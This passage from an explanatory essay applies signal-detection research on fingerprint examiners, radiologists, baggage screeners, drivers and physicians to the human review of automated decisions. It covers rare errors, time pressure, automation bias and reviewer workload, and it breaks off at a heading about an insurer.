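| Different fingers, paired at random | 97% | 73% |

The examiners were no better than the students at recognising prints from the same finger. They were better only at rejecting prints from different fingers, especially when the prints looked alike. If correct matches count as hits, and similar prints from different fingers wrongly judged to match count as false alarms, d′ is about 1.8 for the examiners and about 0.6 for the students.

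Thompson and Tangen conclude that examiners rely heavily on fast recognition learned from thousands of earlier prints, as well as on the careful analysis of details that they describe in court. The two-second result gives this some support. But two seconds is four times as long as most of the mammogram experiments allowed, and it is enough for several eye movements, so some examiners may have had time to compare a few details.

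Further experiments in the same paper show how specialised the skill is:

- With heavy visual noise over the prints, 13 examiners still averaged 87%, compared with 72% for students. The noise hid the small features that examiners usually say they rely on.
- Turning both prints upside down made no difference, whereas upside-down chest X-rays had made radiologists much worse.
- When participants studied 50 prints and tried to pick them out of 100 five minutes later, examiners scored 54% and students 52%, both close to guessing.

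Fingerprint examiners are good at comparing prints in front of them but not at remembering them. Someone reviewing a long queue of matches may not notice that the same print came up an hour earlier.

Training takes a while to improve accuracy. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* describes an experiment in which trainees with an average of three and a half years' experience did about as well as examiners with more than 17. New trainees, who had taken a five-week course or had six months' experience, were no better than untrained people at telling matching prints from similar prints that don't match. They had only become more reluctant to declare a match.

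### Faces and artificial images

Border officers do a similar job when they compare a traveller with a passport photograph. A lifetime of seeing faces does not necessarily make someone an expert at this, because much of that experience comes from recognising people they know, and a traveller is usually a stranger.

Thompson and Tangen draw a related distinction between memory and comparison. People find upside-down faces much harder to recognise, and psychologists often treat this as a sign of expertise with upright ones, but the evidence comes mainly from memory tests. Thompson and Tangen predict that the effect would shrink or disappear if people compared two faces side by side, as it did with fingerprints. If they are right, skill at remembering faces may be a poor guide to who will be good at checking passport photos.

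The fingerprint results suggest that officers would benefit from having more than a couple of seconds, since even people with years of practice made far fewer errors when they could compare the details. Results for faces may differ, because age, lighting and expression can change how the same person looks.

People judging whether a single image is real or AI-generated have no second image to compare it with. A quick look might catch a deformed hand or garbled lettering. If the fake is convincing, the useful evidence may be outside the picture, as with yesterday's head scan. It might be where the file came from or whether the person shown exists.

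## Why rare errors defeat a quick check

In most of these experiments, about half of the images or clips contained a problem, but an overseer at work sees far fewer problems. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 1% of them wrong, so 10,000 decisions include 100 errors. The overseer looks at each decision and flags those that seem wrong, with no bias toward flagging or accepting. The table compares a d′ of 1, which experts reached after a glimpse of a chest X-ray, with a d′ of 2.5, which they reached in free viewing.

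| Out of 10,000 decisions | d′ 1.0 | d′ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 69 | 89 |
| Errors missed | 31 | 11 |
| Sound decisions flagged | 3,054 | 1,046 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2% | 8% |

Even for the overseer with a d′ of 2.5, more than nine in ten flagged decisions are sound. Sound decisions outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so the small share that the overseer flags by mistake outnumbers the errors they catch, even if they catch nearly all of them.

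### When reversing a decision helps

Reversing a yes-or-no decision always changes whether it is correct. If the overseer with a d′ of 1 reverses every decision they flag, they correct 69 errors and create 3,054 new ones. With the 31 errors they missed, that leaves 3,085, which raises the error rate from 1% to about 31%. More accurate software would not lower this rate, because the final decision is wrong whenever the overseer misjudges it. A system that erred only once in 1,000 decisions would also end up at 31%.

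To see when overriding does help, let p be the share of decisions that are wrong, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. For each decision the overseer checks, on average:

errors corrected = p × H

errors created = (1 − p) × F

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, overriding helps only when the first number is larger than the second, which means

H / F > (1 − p) / p

When 1% of decisions are wrong, there are 99 correct decisions for every wrong one. If rejecting a correct decision does as much harm as rejecting a wrong one does good, an overseer helps only if they are more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong decision as a correct one. For an unbiased overseer, that ratio is about 2 with a d′ of 1 and about 8 with a d′ of 2.5, so both overseers do more harm than good.

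They could improve their ratios by demanding more evidence, because a higher criterion reduces false alarms proportionally more than hits. The best criterion is the point at which a borderline case is as likely to be wrong as right. In the equal-width model, that point is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

For a d′ of 1, this gives a criterion of 4.6, at which the overseer catches about 0.002% of errors, or one error in nearly five million decisions. In practice, they should let every decision stand. For a d′ of 2.5, the best criterion is about 1.8. The overseer then catches 28 of the 100 errors and wrongly reverses 10 sound decisions, which lowers the error rate to about 0.8%.

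These results depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where real impressions may not follow the model. An overseer who usually has a d′ of 1 can still safely stop a blatant error, such as a scan of the wrong part of the body.

### When a missed error is much worse

Missing a haemorrhage is usually far worse than moving a healthy patient up the queue. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a false override, H/F has to exceed only 0.99 instead of 99. The best criterion becomes −0.01 for a d′ of 1 and even closer to 0 for a d′ of 2.5, so the overseer should be almost neutral between accepting and overriding the decision.

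If a false override counts as one unit of harm, the unchecked system causes 10,000 units per 10,000 decisions. A neutral overseer reduces that to about 6,100 with a d′ of 1, and to about 2,100 with a d′ of 2.5. Reversing decisions after a glance can therefore be worthwhile even though it makes wrong decisions far more common. But the harm from each false override may not stay fixed. If an emergency department moves 3,054 healthy patients up the queue, the patients with real bleeds will wait longer.

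A second look avoids much of this problem, because a false alarm then takes a few minutes instead of causing a wrong decision. A glance may provide enough evidence for a second look even when it doesn't provide enough to reverse the decision. The 3,123 decisions flagged at a d′ of 1 contain 69 errors, whereas the same number picked at random would contain about 31. At five minutes each, though, the second looks would take 260 hours.

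The second look will also produce some mistakes. Suppose it has a d′ of 2.5, its mistakes are unrelated to those of the glance, and the overseer uses the best criterion for the flagged decisions. The overseer would then correct about 27 errors and create nine, leaving an error rate of about 0.8%. That matches the result of reading all 10,000 decisions carefully, but takes less than a third as many careful readings. The real saving would probably be smaller, because someone who misjudges a case at a glance may well misjudge it again.

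### What rarity does to the overseer

The overseer described so far has the same d′ and criterion however rare errors are, but real people change their behaviour when prevalence, the share of cases that contain a problem, is low. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in displays somewhat like X-rays of luggage. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

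The same thing happens when people get only a glimpse. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed 16 drivers 333-millisecond dashcam clips and told them after each answer whether they were right.

| Clips with a hazard | Hazards missed | False alarms | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 8.6% | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 1.4% | 2.5 | 0.99 |

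The drivers could tell hazards from ordinary traffic about as well in both sessions, but they needed more evidence before reporting a hazard when hazards were rare. In another experiment, drivers missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. The 56.9% figure is rough because each driver saw only five hazards in that session.

The drivers were right, under the override rule, to become more cautious about reporting hazards. In the 4% session, each driver missed about eight of the 20 hazards and raised about seven false alarms in 480 safe clips, for a total of about 15 mistakes. With their error rates from the 50% session, they would have missed four hazards but raised 41 false alarms, for a total of 45. The feedback treated both kinds of mistake alike, so the drivers had little reason to avoid misses in particular. The same adjustment is dangerous on a real road, where a missed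 hazard can kill someone.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found the same pattern. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was on average 1.8 standard deviations more conservative. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The shift in criterion was not reliably different for professionals or for people with a short time limit.

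The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave dull results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked the data they needed for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

### Radiologists and baggage screeners at work

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, so professionals with real patients might not do the same. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's routine breast screening under invented names. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to only one of the 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part, and none of them reported recognising a test case.

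Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists, and the other eight were each found by at least one. The false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could have been due to chance.

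These rates imply that the criterion rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to about 0.2 in the clinic, while d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.4. With only 50 cancers, the drop in d′ could be chance too, or it could come from reading mammograms in the middle of a working day. Evans and colleagues could not separate the effect of prevalence from those of other differences between the clinic and the laboratory. Raising prevalence to 50% in a real clinic would have revealed the experiment, and reading thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory would have taken too long.

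Trained airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Rarity is only part of their difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, far above what rarity alone has produced in the laboratory.

Much larger numbers come from a game in which players check simulated luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professional screeners and had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so some of the gap may be a real loss of sensitivity.

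A particular kind of problem can be much rarer than problems overall. *The ultra-rare-item effect* gives the example of architectural distortions, which appear in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, although about 0.5% show cancer. An overseer faces the same difficulty if a system is wrong 1% of the time but retrieves the wrong day's scan only once in 10,000 cases. Months of catching the system's more common errors would give the overseer almost no practice at catching that one.

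### Giving up the search too soon

Rarity also affects how long people look. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people answered "nothing there" faster when targets were rarer, while the time they took to report a target did not change. They concluded that people set one standard for how suspicious an item must look before they report it and another for how long to search before they give up. Eye-tracking research described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the second standard, as searchers looked directly at fewer objects when targets were rarer.

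Someone who stops searching early will miss any error they haven't reached, however willing they are to report one. They will also see fewer harmless oddities, so both their hits and their false alarms fall. Early quitting can therefore look like a higher criterion, meaning less willingness to report an error, when a score is based on those two measures. In the road experiment, the clip ended after a third of a second whatever the driver did. The drivers could not have missed hazards by stopping early, so they must have become less willing to report what they saw.

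People sometimes answer so quickly that they press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for a tool among up to 18 small photographs of objects. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
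| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools before corrections, so they had noticed many of them a moment too late. People who could not correct themselves also slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they had missed anything. A fast approval screen should have an undo button, which is easy to add, but it helps only with slips that people notice right away. Drivers in a study by Kosovicheva and colleagues could change their answers and still missed 34.1% of rare hazards, compared with 18.0% of common ones.

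### Attempts to fix the problem

Telling people about the effect does not seem to be enough. Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half of the drivers in their 1% and 10% sessions that people often miss rare events and asked them to look out for the rare hazards, but this made no measurable difference.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven other approaches that researchers tried in 2007, including having two people search together, making people respond more slowly, and adding other targets that appeared often. The only approach that worked was interrupting long stretches of rare targets and no feedback with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right. People then found more of the rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

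That is the expected result of lowering the criterion without improving sensitivity. In the 1% example, the overseer with a d′ of 2.5 catches 28 errors and flags 10 sound decisions when using the criterion that minimises mistakes. If bursts moved that overseer to a neutral criterion, they would catch 89 errors but flag 1,046 sound decisions. Bursts therefore make sense when a flag leads to a second look, or when a missed error is very harmful. They could do serious damage if every flag reverses a decision.

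Inserting single test cases has a similar effect, but mainly for the kind of error they contain. In later experiments with letters, people who received occasional test trials with feedback found more of the rare targets, and the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in those trials. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

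Feedback can cause the problem. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that the person was right to report nothing, which teaches them to expect no target. In the road task, drivers who got no feedback after each clip missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Drivers who were told only about the hazards they missed failed to report 25.6% of rare hazards and 16.1% of common ones. Caruso and colleagues likewise found larger criterion shifts in experiments with feedback after every trial, so many laboratory figures may overstate the effect in jobs where people rarely learn whether they were right.

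Officials who check automated decisions may hear mostly about their false alarms. If an official stops a sound decision, a colleague or an applicant will probably complain, but a wrong decision that the official approves may never be discovered. Over time, this feedback would make officials slower to object.

A manager could try to get people to catch more rare errors by exaggerating how many they miss. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) tested such feedback and found that it raised detection. The paper suggests that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. That fits the road experiment at 4% prevalence, with about eight misses and seven false alarms per driver, but not at 50%, with about 40 misses and 19 false alarms. Caruso and colleagues also cite a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback made people too ready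 to report cancer. Misleading overseers about their record is also dishonest and makes it harder for them to judge when to object.

### Overseeing a system that gets worse

Even with plenty of time, doctors who review an accurate system's recommendations can be less accurate than the system alone. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system's recommendations. They could replay each recording as often as they liked. In the first ten cases, the AI was right nine times, but the physicians' final answers were right only 81% of the time.

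At an error rate of 10%, the override rule requires a ratio of hits to false alarms above 9, and the physicians fell short of it. Their final accuracy of 81% means that they rejected nearly 10% of the AI's sound recommendations if they never corrected its one mistake, and about 21% if they always corrected it.

The AI's accuracy then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The required ratio fell to 1.5, then 1, then 0, and the physicians were now more accurate than the AI. But in the last ten cases, when they should have rejected every recommendation, they were right only 58% of the time.

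An overseer can lower their criterion for a failing system only if they realise it is failing. The researchers had told the physicians that the AI was 96% accurate. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether it had changed.

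## How a machine's advice changes a hurried check

The failing AI system in the heart-sounds experiment made physicians less accurate than they were without it. Half of them classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues found that the accuracy of these first answers stayed about the same throughout. The final answers got worse as the AI did, so the physicians must have been changing correct answers to match wrong recommendations.

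This is a form of automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. These physicians had listened to the recording and reached their own view before deferring to the machine's advice, whereas people often picture automation bias as laziness, with someone approving a recommendation they haven't checked. An overseer can fail by skipping the check or by not believing its result, and a remedy for one failure may not help with the other.

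### Why following the advice is cheap

If the emergency radiologist sees the software's verdict of "no bleed" before looking at the scan, they will probably want stronger evidence before reporting a bleed. They may also stop searching sooner because they expect to find nothing. If the software has highlighted a region, they will look there first and may neglect the rest of the scan.

Raising the criterion is sensible up to a point. Imagine a decision aid that is right in 90% of cases, whether or not they contain a problem, and suppose that problems and sound cases are equally common. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and the overseer's impression is independent of the aid's verdict, the best criterion for contradicting the aid is

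c = ln[r / (1 − r)] / d′

where r is the share of the aid's verdicts that are right. This is the same rule that applied to rare errors, with r in place of 1 − p. The less the overseer can see, the more they should defer.

| Overseer | Criterion c | Aid's errors corrected | Correct verdicts overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ 1.0, ignores the aid | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| d′ 1.0, defers half as much as they should | 1.1 | 27% | 5% | 88% |
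| d′ 1.0, defers by the best amount | 2.2 | 4% | 0.4% | 90.1% |
| d′ 2.5, ignores the aid | 0 | 89% | 11% | 89% |
| d′ 2.5, defers by the best amount | 0.9 | 64% | 2% | 95% |

If a deadline reduces the check to a glance, with a d′ of 1, even the best use of that glance yields only about one more correct decision in 750 than approving everything, which is much faster. With a d′ of 2.5, checking yields about one more correct decision in 20, which may well be worth the time. So hurried people who follow a good aid aren't necessarily careless, but they provide little oversight, since they miss 96% of the aid's errors.

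The overseer who defers half as much as they should is less accurate than the aid alone, yet still misses 73% of the aid's errors. People can therefore trust an aid too little and too much at the same time, and the experiments suggest that this is common.

### Searching luggage with an aid

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people look for threats in X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds for each bag. Some worked alone, while others had a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid's advice appeared before people inspected the bag. In the second, it appeared after the inspection but before the final decision.

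Time pressure harmed the performance of people who had no aid. It also harmed people who saw an aid's advice before they searched, but not those who saw it afterwards, even when the aid was the less reliable one. This is probably because advice seen beforehand influences the search itself, instead of adding a second piece of evidence to a search already made.

Neither arrangement made hurrying an advantage, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

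Two later experiments measured how thoroughly people searched. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested 45 people with no screening experience, who looked for guns and knives. Each bag appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants moved a small window over it with the mouse, and the computer recorded how much of the bag they uncovered. One group had five seconds and the other ten. For half of the bags, an aid first showed its verdict as a red or green circle. It was right 85% of the time, and nearly all its errors were false alarms.

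People who had ten seconds per bag judged 90.4% of bags correctly, compared with 83.7% for those who had five. Their sensitivity, on a measure similar to d′, was 2.81, compared with 1.96 for the five-second group. The five-second group also needed more evidence before reporting a weapon. This may be partly because the experiment counted a bag as safe when someone didn't answer in time.

The aid gave so many false alarms that it moved the criterion the other way, making people more willing to report a weapon. Their accuracy fell from 88.3% without the aid to 86.3% with it. They also searched less. People uncovered more of the image when a bag contained no weapon, because they never found a reason to stop, but this extra area fell from 22% of the image without the aid to 18% with it.

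The hurried group did not rely on the aid more than the others did. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the deadline was too mild to force them to, and that the aid was not good enough to justify it. But the hurried group had good reason to rely on it more, because the aid's sensitivity of 2.59 was well above that of people with five seconds, though below that of people with ten.

Time pressure made people depend more on their expectations. When a weapon was present, it was in the same quarter of the image 70% of the time. People with five seconds had a detection rate 4.8 percentage points higher in that quarter than elsewhere, while people with ten seconds found weapons equally often in both areas. A hurried overseer may similarly catch an error where they are used to seeing it but miss the same error in an unusual place.

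In the other experiment, Rieger and Manzey asked people to find letters hidden in a simulated medical image (*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*). Time pressure reduced sensitivity when people worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. Mouse movements showed that people searched less when they had the aid. They kept up their performance by following its recommendations, often without checking them thoroughly, but still did worse than the aid alone.

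| Experiment | Did time pressure harm people with an aid? | People with the aid, compared with the aid alone |
|---|---|---|
| Luggage, advice before inspection | Yes | Mostly worse |
| Luggage, advice after inspection | No | Mostly worse |
| Luggage, 85% reliable aid | Yes | About the same |
| Letters in a medical image | No | Worse |

Stronger time pressure can make people and a good aid more accurate together. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it. Hurried people followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Overseers who improve in this way have mostly stopped overruling the machine, so their results would get worse if the machine did. An organisation that saw the improvement might wrongly conclude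 that its overseers worked well under pressure.

### Marking a place instead of giving a verdict

Software can also show people where to look and leave the decision to them. Liechty gave 60 participants between 250 and 3,000 milliseconds to look for knives in X-rayed bags. They worked alone, with an aid that marked an area, or with an aid that gave a verdict.

Both aids improved sensitivity when they were 90% reliable, and the one that marked an area helped more. The time-accuracy function showed that the marks raised the highest level of performance people could reach compared with working alone, but did not help them approach that level any faster.

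A cluttered bag may be hard to check because there are too many places to look and too many objects that resemble a knife. If so, marking an area improves the person's answer by ruling out most of them, but it doesn't help the person recognise a knife any faster once they are looking at it. Liechty suggests that people may have used the marked area to cross-check their decisions. A verdict without a marked area is harder to use this way, because someone who doubts it has to search the whole bag.

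An aid that raises only the ceiling on d′ helps little when someone gets just a brief glimpse. Suppose a mark raises the ceiling from 2.0 to 2.6 but leaves the intercept at 0.15 seconds and the time constant at 0.8 seconds. The mark then raises d′ from about 0.2 to 0.3 at 250 milliseconds, and from about 1.9 to 2.5 at three seconds.

When the aids were only 60% reliable, the benefit disappeared. Even someone who used such an aid perfectly would have gained little from it. Under the rule for the best criterion, a person with a d′ of 1.5 is right 77% of the time alone, 91% with a 90% reliable aid, and 78% with a 60% reliable one. A slight distraction would cancel that one-percentage-point gain. Unreliable marks also lead people to look in the wrong place when they have three seconds at most.

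### What happens outside the marked area

A mark in the wrong place can also make people miss something else. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested professional airport screeners, 99 of whom were included in the final analysis. The screeners had up to 15 seconds to check each bag for bombs, guns and knives. An automated aid looked only for explosives and put a red frame around anything suspicious.

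Every screener saw 32 false frames. In one group, all of these were on harmless bags. In another, all were on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third group saw an even mixture. The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher in the two groups where some frames drew attention away from a weapon. The frames had less effect on how often screeners missed guns, which are easier to spot.

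The average probably understates the harm on bags with false frames. In the group where every false frame was on a bag with a weapon, only half of the knife bags had a false frame. If the frames did no harm on the other half, the loss on the framed bags was closer to 16 points.

The screeners recognised many of the false frames as false, but that wasn't enough to protect them from mistakes. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners may have correctly decided a framed object was harmless and then stopped searching, though the study did not track eye movements. Similarly, a radiologist could correctly dismiss a highlighted calcium deposit on a head scan and never look at the bleed on the other side.

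The screeners provided useful oversight of the aid's main job, which was to mark bombs. The aid marked 75% of the bombs and the screeners found 90–93% of all the bombs, so they must have found at least 60% of those the aid missed. They had been trained to recognise bombs, they had up to 15 seconds, and the evidence was in the image.

### Telling good advice from bad

An overseer needs to follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) measured how well 129 members of the public could do this. Participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether they belonged to the same person. Then they saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

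The advice raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%. People gained most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds, and the advice largely made up for the shorter look. But they would have reached 92.3% if they had always followed the advice.

The paper's counts also suggest, roughly, that people were only slightly more willing to accept a correction than a mistake. They switched about half the time when their first answer was wrong and the system was right, and about 40% of the time when their first answer was right and the system was wrong.

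The experiment made the system's errors hard to catch. The faces had disappeared by the time the system gave its verdict, so anyone who disagreed had to choose between the verdict and their own memory. The errors were also on pairs that a real algorithm had found close to the borderline. People switched to the system's answer most often when they had been guessing, which is reasonable, but it means that human checking offers the least protection in the hardest cases. Hua and colleagues did not find that shorter viewing led people to accept more of the system's errors, but with only two errors at each speed, they could easily have missed such an effect.

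Professional experience helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
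|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare readers' accuracy when the suggestion was right with their accuracy when it was wrong, not with their accuracy unaided, so some of the gap exists because good advice helped them. Still, the most experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

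Nurses and nursing students showed the same weakness. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) proposed a way to test people and AI together in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated how concerned they were about them (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Depending on the condition, they saw a predicted risk of an emergency, notes on the relevant data, both, or neither.

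AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), written by the researchers, reports that participants became 53–67% better at separating emergencies from other cases when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The drop can exceed 100% because the score is the difference between participants' concern for emergencies and their concern for other cases. For example, if participants rate emergencies four points higher than other cases without AI, rating both the same with AI is a 100% drop, and rating emergencies 0.8 points lower is a 120% drop.

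The algorithm got some cases wrong that participants handled easily without it, and an overseer ought to catch such errors. But according to AI Frontiers, participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and the notes hardly changed their ratings when a prediction was also on the screen, even if data in the notes contradicted it. Explanations can sometimes help, though. Tatasciore and Loft say in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* that making an aid more transparent can help people use it more accurately.

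The heart-sounds experiment gave the physicians even stronger clues that something was wrong. In the last ten cases, the system gave only wrong recommendations and showed a visual trace from one recording while playing the sound of another. The physicians who judged first could also compare their own answers with the AI's. If a physician is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree with the AI in 30% of cases when it is 90% accurate and in 75% of cases when it is always wrong.

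But judging first did not make the physicians more likely to notice the decline. Three in each group of 24 mentioned it unprompted. When asked directly, eight in the judge-first group reported it, compared with ten in the other group.

As the AI got worse, the physicians who judged first became less confident in their first answers, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated accuracy of 96%, which was no longer true, led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's when the two disagreed.

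### Whether to judge before seeing the advice

Asking people to answer before they see the machine's recommendation should protect them from automation bias, since they can't use the recommendation as a substitute for looking. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments support this, at least under time pressure. The heart-sounds experiment seems to contradict it. In its last ten cases, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

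That difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because it amounts to little more than one recording per physician, and a simple comparison of the two groups' averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.09. The paper does report a statistically significant difference in how the groups' accuracy changed over the whole experiment (p = 0.037). It is safest to conclude only that judging first did not help these physicians, without claiming that it harmed them.

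Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested both orders with and without a time limit. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicine for sick aliens. Those under time pressure had a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, with an on-screen countdown. In the main experiment, with 316 people, the best medicine scored 1 and an acceptable one scored 0.5. The AI alone averaged 0.70. The last column shows how often people gave the AI's answer when it was not the best one.

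| Advice | Time pressure | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Before own answer | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Before own answer | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without a time limit, seeing the advice first made no reliable difference. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were clearly more likely to follow poor advice. They also finished each puzzle 14 seconds sooner, and they scored about as well overall because quickly accepting good advice made up for accepting more bad advice.

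This partly explains the conflict. The physicians had no deadline and could replay each recording, so their conditions were like those in which the order made little difference to the puzzle solvers. Rieger and Manzey's participants had 4.5 seconds when hurried, and the order did matter for them.

The type of task probably matters too. A puzzle solver can use the rules on the screen to prove the AI wrong, which may be why people with AI advice scored higher than the AI alone in this experiment. Physicians who hear a faint murmur can't prove it is there, and committing to an answer first gives them little reason to defend it against a system they believe is 96% accurate. The people matching faces had also answered first, and they still gave up many correct answers.

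The effect of expertise is harder to assess. The puzzle solvers needed no special knowledge, while the physicians rated their own skill at listening to hearts as average, and nearly half had no professional experience. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not change their results, but a trial with 48 people can't rule out a benefit for specialists who know they are good at the task.

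When people answer first and then reconsider after seeing an AI's advice, the effect of time pressure depends on which step is cut shorter. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao in which less time for the first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI. Less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it. An overseer who judges first and then has only a second to respond to the advice may therefore reject good corrections as well as bad ones.

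Judging a problem before seeing the machine's advice helps some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who often followed poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. Under time pressure, these people scored about 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and about 70% when they saw it after making their own judgment. People who rarely followed poor advice did about equally well either way, so judging first mainly slowed them down. This comparison was exploratory and would be worth repeating with professionals.

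An earlier experiment in the same paper alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After people had worked under time pressure, they kept similar habits in the blocks without a timer. If professionals do the same, a radiologist who learns on a busy night to glance at the software's result and move on may keep doing so when there is more time.

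## Review at volume and what the law asks

Whether a radiologist has time for more than a glance on a busy night depends on how many cases arrive and how many people share them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the condition for reviewing everything properly:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs to review in a period, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. Suppose a benefits office makes 2,000 automated decisions a day, and an official needs five minutes to check each one against the applicant's documents. The checks take V × L, or 10,000 minutes a day. An official who spends seven hours a day checking provides 420 minutes, so the office needs 24 officials. If it has only three, C is 1,260 minutes, which allows about 38 seconds for each decision.

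If the three officials took five minutes per decision, they would check 252 a day, about one in eight, and the other 1,748 would take effect unchecked. A staff of 24 could check them all at that pace, but with only 80 minutes a day to spare across the whole team. If one of them were ill, the others would have to hurry or leave 68 decisions unchecked.

The result depends heavily on the value of L. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and a manager could meet the condition on paper by declaring that 38 seconds is a proper review. Finding a realistic value for L requires measuring how accuracy rises with reviewing time.

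An organisation may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded, because it sees only the errors they catch. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 decisions are wrong and the officials catch 80% of those errors. They catch 16 a day and miss four. If the number of decisions doubles and hurrying cuts the share of errors they catch to 40%, they still catch 16 a day but miss 24.

Hiring more people helps only for a while if the work keeps growing by a steady percentage. If the yearly growth rate is g, multiplying the staff by k is enough for ln(k)/ln(1 + g) years. At 30% growth, doubling the staff is enough for 2.6 years. Naito expects such growth where anyone can submit material and AI makes it easy to write. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. That month may be exceptional,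 though, and a hospital has more control over its caseload than a patent office does.

### An insurer that averaged 1.2 seconds

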